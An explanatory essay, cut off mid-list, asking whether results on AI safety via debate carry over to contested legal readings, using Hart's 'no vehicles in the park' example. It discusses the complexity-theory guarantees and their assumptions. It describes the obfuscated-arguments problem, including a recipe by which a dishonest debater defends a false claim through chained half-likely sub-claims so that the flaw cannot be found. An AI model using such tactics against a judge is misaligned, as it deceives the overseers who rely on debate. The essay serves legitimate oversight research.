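# Do AI debate results carry over to contested readings of a legal text?

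## What is AI debate, and why would anyone use it to settle what a legal text means?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the method. Nearly all the theory and experiments since then concern questions with a known answer, such as which digit a mostly hidden picture shows or what happened in a short story. Disputes over the meaning of a statute, a contract or a constitution differ because lawyers can agree on every fact and still disagree about what the text requires. It is an open question whether the results carry over to such disputes.

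### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues began from the different ways in which a person can teach a machine. Some tasks a person can simply demonstrate, and the machine imitates. Other tasks are beyond the person's own powers but easy to recognise when done well, like a simulated robot's backflip. Harder still are tasks where the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation alongside, because the flaw is too subtle. A second AI system could point out the flaw. But its criticism might be mistaken too, in a way the person also cannot see, so something has to criticise the criticism, and so on down. Debate turns this regress into a game with five steps:

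1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of disagreement down to a statement small enough for the judge to assess, instead of listing every consideration about beaches and weather. A debater with no reply left loses. If both argue well, the line they followed is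 evidence about all the lines they left out, much as one game between two professional Go players helps an amateur guess which of them is stronger.

Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater that wants to win should tell the truth, since an equally capable opponent would expose a falsehood. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that has to be tested in each setting. They also note that a reader could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Law calls for further care because a statement can be a lie only if there is something for it to be false about. When two debaters defend rival readings of an ambiguous clause, it is not obvious that either of them is lying.

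AI debate partly resembles a courtroom. In the original design, the debaters choose what to argue and may even pick the same answer, whereas a barrister argues the client's side. Irving and colleagues still thought legal argument was a useful analogy, because experts in court also explain details to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. In their own experiments, they assigned the sides, so one debater had to defend a wrong answer.

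To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody replies. If judges do better after debates than after consultancies, merely listening to a well-informed speaker cannot explain the difference. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) is a standard reference for this comparison. The debaters in that study were people arguing over questions about stories.

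Scoring either method requires ground truth, which is an answer fixed independently of the debate that can be used to mark the verdict right or wrong. A question about a story has ground truth if its author settled the answer in advance. Without ground truth, an experimenter can still measure how often judges change their minds or how confident they feel, but not how accurate their verdicts are.

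### Training method or one-off procedure

Debate was conceived as a way to train AI. A model debates a copy of itself on many questions and is rewarded when the judge rules in its favour, so it learns to do whatever wins. People do not have time to judge every round, so another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge in their place. After training, the model can answer a user's question without a debate, so the game stops at step 2. The hope is that the model will have learned that falsehoods lose, and will therefore give a true answer.

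A court or an arbitration body might want a simpler procedure that it could run once, on finished models, for the dispute in front of it. Two general-purpose models would argue opposite sides, and the judge's verdict would be used directly. The argument that honesty is the winning strategy applies less strongly here, because it concerns debaters who have learned to play the game nearly as well as possible, and these models have not been trained with debate rewards. The judge would still benefit from hearing objections that would not otherwise have come up.

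Evidence about one use is therefore weak evidence about the other. If judges reach better verdicts after reading debates between off-the-shelf models, that supports the one-off procedure, but it doesn't show how a model would behave after a million rounds of reward from the same judges. The harm from a bad judge also differs. If a judge slightly favours literal readings without good reason, this may change the verdict in a single one-off debate. In training, the model would learn that bias, which would then affect every answer it gives about any legal text.

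### No vehicles in the park

The standard example of a disputed reading comes from an exchange in the *Harvard Law Review* between two legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car. Hart's doubtful cases were bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes (the passage is reproduced on Harvard's *legal theory* page on Fuller). He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

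Fuller attacked the core by imagining that some patriots want to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, so if the word's ordinary meaning decided clear cases, this one would be clear, and it does not seem to be. *Positivism and fidelity to law* (Fuller, 1958) held that interpreters look for the objectives of whole provisions, not the meanings of single words. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) takes the truck as Fuller's ground for a sweeping conclusion, that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. Schauer is careful to say that Fuller was answering what he believed Hart to be claiming.

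An ambulance, which is not on Hart's list, is a useful case to compare with the truck. It is a moving vehicle and brings the noise and danger that such a rule presumably exists to prevent, yet hardly anyone would want the driver fined. Lawyers who agree on this can still disagree about why. One may think the rule contains an unwritten exception for emergencies, while another may think it does forbid the ambulance but the authorities should decline to enforce it.

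Both cases involve contested readings, which are interpretations of a legal text that competent, informed lawyers disagree about. The invented details below help separate what people can check from what they cannot.

| | The ambulance | The truck on a pedestal |
|---|---|---|
| What anyone can check | It drove in to reach a patient. The nearest gate for pedestrians was 400 metres away. The rule contains no written exception for emergencies. | The engine still runs. Bolts hold the wheels to the plinth. The council's minutes record complaints about noise and accidents, and nothing about memorials. |
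| What remains when everyone agrees on all of that | Does a rule with no written exception for emergencies nevertheless have one? | Is a truck that nobody will ever drive a "vehicle" for the purpose of this rule? |

Debate could help with checkable facts. If a debater misquotes the minutes or invents an exception, the opponent can show the judge the page. This would be valuable because real disputes involve many such facts, often in files that judges don't have time to read.

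Now suppose both debaters agree on every fact about the truck. One argues that a truck is a vehicle and that the council chose a general word. The other replies that the council wanted to prevent noise and accidents, and that a truck on a plinth causes neither. Neither has said anything false. If they keep arguing, the disagreement narrows to whether the words or the purpose should govern when the two conflict. The holiday debate ended at the delivery time of a passport, which the judge could look up, but this one ends at a question that lawyers have long argued about and that is at least as hard as the original one.

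Irving and colleagues observe, while discussing evidence that the judge cannot see, that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The coin did land one way, but philosophers of law disagree about whether the question of the truck has a right answer at all. In the original design, the judge is supposed to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that ignorance is justified. A debater could use this provision to argue that the rule does not settle whether the truck is allowed. That might be the most honest argument available, but it is of limited use to a court judge, who still has to decide whether the memorial goes up.

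### Machines that already read legal texts

AI systems have begun to draft decisions in real disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, the largest private provider of arbitration in the United States, opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. According to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Parties opt in and confirm that the system has understood their submissions, and a human arbitrator reviews the outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* lists contract review among the issues in such cases and reports that the association expects to move eventually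 into consumer and employment law.

The human arbitrator may do only a modest share of the work. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) quotes the association's technology chief as saying that the whole concept is "to let the AI lead", with the human there to review and validate. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, doubts that such review will remain effective when judges have many cases to check. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicts that a judge who faces a thousand machine recommendations will end up approving them because of pressure on time and money.

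The reviewing arbitrator's position is close to what debate researchers call consultancy. The arbitrator has both parties' papers but reads a single reasoned draft for a single outcome, and the association's description includes no second system to attack the draft. Adding one is an obvious idea that should appeal to lawyers in particular. Suttle points to the old principle *audi alteram partem*, under which a decision-maker must hear both sides before deciding.

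Courts are moving more cautiously, and they differ in what they let AI do. In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys have been testing a tool that summarises motions and helps draft tentative rulings, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). The court told CalMatters that it runs the tests on motions it has already decided, though its contract also allows live cases. In a trial with 22 judges, the Superior Court of Quebec let AI assistants translate, correct citations and find statutory provisions, but did not authorise them to draft judgments or interpret the law, according to its *AI Pilot Project Summary of Results*.

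Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers a future institution built around AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Its founders would write a constitution, align an AGI to understand the text and aim to enforce it, and store copies of the AGI in several places. As later systems learned and changed, people could reload the original to check that those systems still adhered to their original goals. Forethought compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and treating their views on the US Constitution, rather than the Supreme Court's, as decisive.

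Asking the framers would not settle every dispute about the US Constitution, since by 1791 Madison and Hamilton disagreed over whether it allowed Congress to charter a national bank. Reloading an original AGI has a similar limit, because it would show whether a successor had drifted from the original but not whether the original had read the constitution correctly. In a case that no drafter foresaw, the two might disagree with no human competent to choose between them. Debate is a natural candidate for resolving such a disagreement, because the original and the successor would argue over the disputed clause and human judges would only need to follow the argument. But this checks an interpreter's fidelity only if debate favours the more faithful reading when nobody can look the answer up.

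### What transfer would require

Transfer means that a guarantee or a measured benefit of debate on checkable questions also holds for contested readings. A theorem could establish this, but a proof that the honest debater wins depends on assumptions, such as that the judge can correctly settle the last small statement to which the debate narrows. The conclusion holds for the dispute about the truck if all of those assumptions do. If one of them fails, debate might still work there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

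A benefit found in an experiment could also carry over to legal texts, provided that whatever caused it is still present. In many experiments the debaters have seen a text or picture that the judge has not, because it is easier to give debaters more information than to make them reason better. If judges in such a study improve because debaters quote passages the judge could not see, a similar gain should appear for an arbitrator who has not read the whole contract file. We would have no reason to expect that gain in the park case, where the judge has already read all five words of the rule. If judges improve because opponents expose bad inferences, more of the gain might carry over, since people also draw bad inferences about contested clauses. We cannot tell from a rise in accuracy alone which of these caused it.

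## What do the theorems about debate prove, and which of their assumptions fail for a contested reading?

To prove theorems about debate, researchers replace the human judge with something simple enough to reason about. In the earliest theorem the judge is a short computer program, and in later ones it is a source of yes-or-no answers representing human opinion. Researchers then work out which questions such a judge can settle correctly with the help of two debaters. They use tools from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

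### How a huge dispute shrinks to one step

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with prime numbers. In a small version of their example, a debater claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. A judge who can only test one number at a time would need up to a million tests to check this claim, so the debater must also say how many of the primes lie below 500,000. If it gives the true figure, 41,538, its total implies 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many. If it gives any other figure, its count for the lower half is wrong. The opponent names a half with a wrong count, and the debater has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty halvings, the two sides disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge tests that number. Apart from this one test, the judge only has to check that the halves add up.

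The general theorem concerns a class of problems called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it has to run. "Modest" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns is one of them. If H is the judge and q is the question, the answer is yes when

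∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

One debater can make an opening statement and then answer whatever the opponent replies, round after round, so that the judge finally says yes. A quick judge working alone can settle only easy problems. With one adviser, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. Each further round of reply adds harder problems. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

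The theorem starts from a problem that already has a right answer, then shows that one can choose a judge for whom perfect play finds that answer. This order matters for law because nobody chooses the judge in a dispute over a statute to fit the answer. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies and did not claim to have proved anything about people.

### Putting people into the theorem

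In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted a protocol that asks people very few questions. They also wanted the honest debater to need little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Their motivating example is legal. An AI system drafts a law or a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, and no expert has time to read every draft. Human judgement defines what counts as correct in this example, including, in the worst case, the judgement of an actual court.

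The theorems model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. Written instructions specify which questions to ask the oracle and how to use its answers. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is simple. One debater writes out every step of following the instructions, including its predictions of what people would answer. The other debater points to one step it thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, so a person has to answer at most one question.

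Real people disagree, so in the main version the oracle answers each question at random, with a fixed probability of yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. A debater that excludes a study has to state what share of human raters would see the flaw, say three quarters. If the opponent challenges this figure, the raters vote, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The protocol therefore rewards accurate forecasts of the raters' votes, and the model does not separately represent whether the study is really flawed.

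The theorem needs two conditions, one of which defines what it means for a question to have an answer. Suppose someone follows the instructions faithfully and gets random human replies along the way. The answer is yes if this process ends in yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3. Every question the theorem covers must meet one of these thresholds. The exact fractions are a convention, but there has to be some gap around one half.

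The other is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far small changes in single judgements can move the final result. If the probability of yes changes by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of a final yes must change by less than K points, for some fixed number K. This can go wrong with a long checklist. Suppose all 100 items have to pass, and people pass each one 99.9 per cent of the time. The whole list then passes about 90 per cent of the time, but if the rate for each item drops by one point, to 98.9 per cent, the list passes only 33 per cent of the time. If a legal test has five elements and a claimant must prove them all, a one-point change in each element moves the result by at most five points. Legal tests of ordinary length should therefore cause little trouble, though a contract with hundreds of interlocking clauses might.

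When both conditions hold, the judge says yes at least 3/5 of the time if the correct answer is yes and at most 2/5 of the time if it is no. Repeating the debate and taking the majority answer makes the result as reliable as one likes. The number of human replies needed depends on K, not on the length of the procedure, but it can still be large. With K equal to 1, the published protocol has the judge sample a challenged question about 20 million times, because the debater's forecast must be accurate to within a sixth of a percentage point. The constants are probably better suited to the proof than to practice. But any version has to estimate how opinion is divided, and a single court judge's answer is not enough to do that.

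A later theorem concerns how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide correctly. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other writes the address of a faulty step. The judge reads only the address and three values at that point, which is about 23 bits for a computation of a million steps. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. An input of a million bits, roughly a contract of 20,000 words, needs around 20. This would save an arbitrator a great deal of reading if the theorem's assumptions held, namely that everyone knows in advance the exact function they are computing and that the debaters have unlimited computing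 power. The paper leaves questions about human values open.

### What the proofs take for granted

Four assumptions about the question and the judge run through these results.

1. A fixed procedure defines the right answer before the debate starts.
2. The dispute breaks into smaller ones, and everyone accepts the rule for combining their answers.
3. The judge can settle the last small question.
4. The judge's errors are random, not systematic.

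Counting primes meets all four. The caffeine review plausibly comes close, because the researcher wrote the instructions and trained raters tend to agree on most of the steps.

The theorems also make assumptions about the debaters. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two AI systems with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful. These concerns apply to any subject, and the paper addresses them with protocols that use a single AI system. Those protocols still need a procedure that defines the answer, so they do not help with the truck on its pedestal, where no such procedure exists.

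The assumption about random errors is fragile even on ordinary questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if the oracle is simply wrong about some set of questions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) later studied debaters that must learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. It constructs cases in which the best debaters make d mistakes in total if the judge never errs, but a number at least proportional to d times k if the judge errs in k rounds. The debaters' error rate can stay several times higher than the judge's, whereas in many standard learning problems the learner's error rate eventually falls to about the rate of errors in its feedback.

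*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) concerns a person checking a single model's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, and whoever uses the protocol must supply both rates. For citations in a legal brief, one could measure the first rate by planting false citations and counting how many get through. This method doesn't work for readings of the truck, because there is no reading that everyone knows to be false.

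### The truck when readers split 55 to 45

Suppose 100 competent lawyers read the rule, and 55 say it forbids the truck on its pedestal while 45 say it does not. The simplest procedure is to ask one of them at random. This takes only one step, so the Lipschitz condition holds with K at about 1. The probability of yes is 0.55, between 1/3 and 2/3, so the question has no answer under the theorem's definition. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about what the debate will produce.

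If 0.55 replaces 2/3 and 1/3 in the proof's inequalities, two debaters who follow the protocol would get a yes roughly 52 to 62 per cent of the time, which is close to the split among the lawyers. A council that ran the debate once would be tossing a slightly weighted coin, although the transcript might look like a reasoned decision.

Asking more people can restore the guarantee, but it changes the question to what most lawyers think. Chen and colleagues suggest reducing uncertainty in human judgement generally by rephrasing the question, or by asking several people and taking the majority. If a procedure polls 1,001 lawyers drawn at random from a profession that splits 55 to 45 in favour of yes, the majority will say yes more than 99 per cent of the time. That probability is well above 2/3, so the guarantee holds again, but K is larger because a shift of six points in legal opinion would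 usually reverse the result. The poll settles the meaning of the rule only if a text means what most lawyers think it means, which is itself a contested theory of interpretation.

A majority vote corrects random mistakes well. If nine raters in ten spot a flaw in a study and the tenth misses it because of tiredness, polling removes the error. The 45 lawyers' answers were not mistakes of this kind. Many of them will have read the rule in light of its purpose, and they will read the next rule the same way, so each lawyer's replies to related questions are correlated. The model, however, treats every reply as an independent draw, even when the same question is asked twice, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) state explicitly in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

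### The truck when the method is fixed

Suppose the council has also adopted a rule that words in its regulations carry their ordinary dictionary meaning and that readers must ignore purpose. The same 100 lawyers apply the rule, whether or not they agree with it, and 90 say that the truck is a vehicle. The probability of yes is now 0.9, so the guarantee applies again. By the proof's inequalities, an honest debater arguing for yes would win at least 85 per cent of single debates, and repeating the debate would reduce the remaining chance of error.

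If the council had instead adopted the opposite rule, that a prohibition covers only the harm it was meant to prevent, 90 of the 100 would say that the memorial may stay. The guarantee would be about as strong as before, but it would support the opposite verdict. Both theorems are sound, and each proves what its own method yields.

Lechner and colleagues generalize this point. They call a judge valid if, for every question, exactly one answer has a defence that survives every possible reply. Each valid judge therefore determines one set of right answers, which is the ground truth in their model. A judge who always follows the dictionary and a judge who always follows the text's purpose can both be valid. Honest debaters would win before each of them while arguing for opposite outcomes.

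So the lawyers who disagreed about the truck will now disagree about the method, and debating the method as well barely helps. Suppose 55 of the 100 lawyers prefer the dictionary rule and 45 prefer the purpose rule. The procedure picks one lawyer at random to choose the method, then another at random to apply it. The probability of yes is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.54, which is almost exactly where the question started.

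The theorem can still be useful to lawyers when the method of interpretation is settled. Parties to a contract, for example, can agree in advance that an arbitrator will apply the plain meaning of the words. A debate that reliably finds that meaning then gives them what they asked for and saves a great deal of reading. The guarantee is much less useful for statutes and constitutions, where the method itself is often in dispute.

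Even with an agreed method, the guarantee covers only the verdict, not the reasons for it. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can often choose among several ways of winning, and can use that choice to convey things the question did not require. This matters more in law than in counting primes, because later courts rely on the reasons. A debater could win the truck case by arguing that every truck is a vehicle, or that this one is because its engine still runs. Those two reasons could lead a later court to different verdicts on a memorial truck with no engine.

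### Could a longer tree of reasons end in agreement?

A defender of debate can reply that the examples above don't break the question into small enough steps. Lawyers who disagree about whether the truck is a vehicle might still agree on hundreds of smaller steps beneath that question if someone spelled them out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the doubly-efficient paper, gives a theoretical reason to hope so. It treats both human judgement and whatever an AI system does as computations. On a widely held assumption about computers, one can therefore translate the AI system's reasoning into steps that people can judge, without an explosive increase in length. The translation could still be far too long to write down, according to the post.

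The reply is right about some disputes. The post describes Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted New York laws and gave himself enormous power through a few key phrases that the legislators did not notice. Two lawyers who skimmed such a bill might well have disagreed about what it did, and a debater could have ended the disagreement by pointing to the key phrase. Some contested readings probably persist because nobody has followed every cross-reference, and a debate that follows the right one would settle them.

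In the truck example, a lawyer's judgement can be translated into small steps that form a tree of reasons for that lawyer's conclusion. The judgement of a colleague who reached the opposite conclusion is just as much a computation, so it can be translated into a tree too. The argument from computation shows that both trees exist, but it gives no reason to think they will reach the same conclusion.

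Majority agreement on each step also doesn't guarantee majority agreement on the whole argument. If the conclusion that the truck must go depends on six steps, and a different ten of the 100 lawyers reject each one, then 60 lawyers reject some step and only 40 accept them all. Each step still has the support of 90 lawyers, so putting each one to a randomly chosen lawyer gives six yeses with probability 0.9^6, or about 0.53, which is back in the gap where the theorem gives no guarantee. A majority vote on each step gives a firm yes to a conclusion that most of the lawyers may reject. Legal theorists call this conflict the doctrinal paradox, and courts with several judges face it when they decide whether to vote on the issues or on the outcome.

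*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all parties agree at the start on the rule for combining the steps. The rule might require every sub-claim to be true, or only a majority of them. Irving and colleagues had already noted that debate handles several lines of evidence perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines them, and that it is unclear what happens otherwise. In the truck case, the combining rule is itself in dispute, because two lawyers can accept every small step and still disagree about whether words or purpose should prevail.

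Suppose they somehow agreed to count considerations and go with the majority. Li and colleagues work through a similar case, with published studies as the considerations. If a debater claims that two thirds of the studies support its view when no majority does, it must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies. Checking at random one of the studies it counts as support then exposes a lie with probability at least 1/4. If it claims 50 out of 99, a single misreported study could reverse the result, and the opponent would have to check all fifty to be sure of finding it. Their protocol therefore lets the opponent win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to such errors, even if the count of 50 was honest. A debater that truthfully reported a 50–49 balance of legal considerations would lose in the same way, and its defeat would not be evidence for the other reading.

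Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such a problem if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method with an equivalent limit. The restriction is sensible when the individual judgements are fuzzy, but the near balance of considerations that makes some cases hard also puts them outside the guarantee.

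Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether a debate has reached a stopping point by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, the debate is not working. A judge hearing the truck case might lean towards removal whenever one debater quotes the rule, and towards the memorial whenever the other recalls its purpose. If this continues throughout the debate, the last speaker wins. Neither reading then has a defence that survives every reply, so in Lechner and colleagues' terms the judge is not valid and there is no right answer that honest play could reach. A judge who does settle has not necessarily found the right reading either, since someone who always follows the dictionary will settle after the first statement whatever the debaters say next.

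## Can a debater win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find, and does this happen in law?

Irving and colleagues proved their theorem for debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find where a false argument goes wrong. Real debaters cannot always do this. A physicist may be certain that a colleague's long derivation is wrong because a simpler calculation gives a different answer, and still fail to find the mistake. If the rules accept any argument in which the opponent cannot find a flaw, a dishonest debater can win by hiding the flaw well enough.

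### Physics puzzles with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran into this problem while staging debates with people standing in for the AI systems. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but mislead most readers. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Debaters who understood the physics argued for a right and a wrong answer before judges who did not. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a target for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

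Free-text debates did not work reliably, even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team therefore introduced a stricter format. Each debater backed its position with two to four short claims, the other side raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate by ruling on the last, narrow dispute.

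This made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters could still build long arguments with a mistake buried somewhere inside. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. It arises when both debaters know that a conclusion is wrong and three further things are true of the argument for it:

- A small number of faulty steps is enough to make it invalid.
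- It is so long that no simple way of searching it is likely to turn up a fault.
- Neither debater knows where the faults are, so the honest one can only reply that every step has a small chance of being wrong.

Now suppose the honest debater has a long argument that is correct but would also collapse if a few steps failed. The dishonest debater replies that there must be a flaw somewhere but admits that it can't say where. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely enough to trust it, and another who thinks a flaw is too likely. Checking a step rarely distinguishes the cases, because almost all the steps in the dishonest argument are right too. The problem goes away if the honest debater can convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

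A spot check does little to show whether a long argument is sound. If each of 200 steps is 99.5 per cent likely to be sound, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 are sound is 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent, so the argument probably contains a mistake. If exactly one step is flawed, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. A judge who began by thinking no flaw and exactly one flaw equally likely, and who found all ten steps sound, should now be about 51 per cent confident in the argument. Reaching 90 per cent would take 178 checks. Barnes and Christiano point out that with that much time, the debaters might as well write out their arguments in full and have someone check every line.

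### A number with no known factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows a number is not prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If the honest debater says only that one of the claims must be false, the dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof of the test must contain a mistake, without locating it.

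They call the example simplistic and do not think debate would fail on it. The honest debater could explain that looking for a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then count in the proof's favour. In the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked more alike. One honest argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

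To defend a false claim F with an argument whose flaw nobody can find, a debater can pick a related statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, then assert both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these must be false, but nobody can tell which. The debater then defends each of the two in the same way. After eight rounds there are 256 statements, one of which is false, and each looks 99.6 per cent likely to be true.

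There is only limited evidence that debaters can use this recipe at will. Barnes told Daniel Filan, in a podcast interview on AI safety research, that the team had come up with a number of such arguments and judged informally that the method would work in general. They had not shown this robustly by experiment.

### Making the prover find the error

Doubly-efficient debate avoids hidden flaws by making one debater write out every step, which is impractical when the argument is very long. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the two debaters different jobs:

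1. The prover states an answer and breaks it into a few sub-claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one that the judge can decide directly.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting which way the estimator is wrong, and the stakes rise every round. So an estimator that suspects a hidden flaw no longer has to find it.

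Suppose that exactly one of the 200 steps is false and, for simplicity, that all of them are debated in one round. The estimator can say without contradiction that the conclusion is almost certainly wrong and that each step, taken alone, is 99.5 per cent likely to be right. To earn a substantial reward, the prover has to find a step where the estimate is badly off, but it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Whichever step it picks, the estimate will probably be off by only half a percentage point, which earns the prover almost nothing.

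But a dishonest estimator can give the same figures when all 200 steps are correct. The honest prover picks a step, it turns out to be right, and the estimate is again only half a point off. Because the protocol has no way to distinguish the two cases, it has to reject both arguments.

The protocol can accept an argument only if it is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the probability of each sub-claim can overturn the conclusion with probability at most ρ times ε. When all 200 steps have to hold, ρ is 200, so errors of half a percentage point can completely overturn the conclusion. When a claim needs a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4, so the same errors can overturn it at most 2 per cent of the time.

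Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover that has a stable argument, and knows the answer to every sub-claim in it, can secure a fixed positive reward whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, using comparable computing effort, that makes lying unprofitable on average. This holds even if the prover's argument is unstable.

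An early version of the paper had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the others. Three of the authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

A designer can set the tolerance high enough to admit the honest 200-step argument, but this shrinks the gap between the rewards for honesty and dishonesty. The later protocol by Li and colleagues has the same trade-off, although it makes honesty the best policy on every question, not just on average. If a false argument has 200 steps that must all hold, one run of their protocol may have only a 1 in 200 chance of catching the flaw. Catching it 95 per cent of the time would take about 600 runs, which is more work than reading all 200 steps once.

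### How much does this solve?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the result in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, where Barnes replied. She admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also found the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment and added that most experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect the problem.

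Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, was less ready to concede. He asked whether the paper had at least limited the problem to completeness, so that a hidden flaw could make an honest debater lose but could not make a dishonest one win. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough to get soundness, but it is hard to accept the honest arguments that look the same. She did not think the protocol solved the physics examples from her original post.

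The mathematics is not in dispute, so the remaining question is how often an honest debater can find a stable argument. Barnes allowed that the human debaters may have used poor tactics and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often such evidence exists in practice.

Barnes's objection has more force in law than in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. This is reasonable if the alternative to accepting an argument is to do nothing. A court judge choosing between two readings does not have that option, because rejecting the argument for one usually means adopting the other. When a fact is unproved, the party with the burden of proof loses by default. Courts have defaults for only some questions about a text's meaning, such as the rule that an ambiguous contract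 term is read against the party that drafted it. Where there is no default, the verdict is wrong if an honest debater loses, assuming there is a right verdict.

The protocol also assumes that the estimator knows roughly what the prover knows. When a commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not, Irving replied that the two are supposed to be the same model or similar ones. A stronger or very different prover could steer the argument in ways the estimator couldn't counter. This matters if each side in a lawsuit brings its own model, since one model may have been trained on an archive that the other was not.

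### A chain of historical claims

In law, the closest thing to a long derivation is a historical argument about what a clause meant when someone wrote it. Suppose the council adopted the park rule in 1921, and a debater defending the truck on its pedestal claims that "vehicle" then meant only something in use for transport. The argument might have six links:

1. The town clerk copied the rule from a neighbouring town.
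2. That town had taken the word from a county by-law.
3. The county had taken it from a highways statute.
4. A court had read the statute as covering only conveyances in use.
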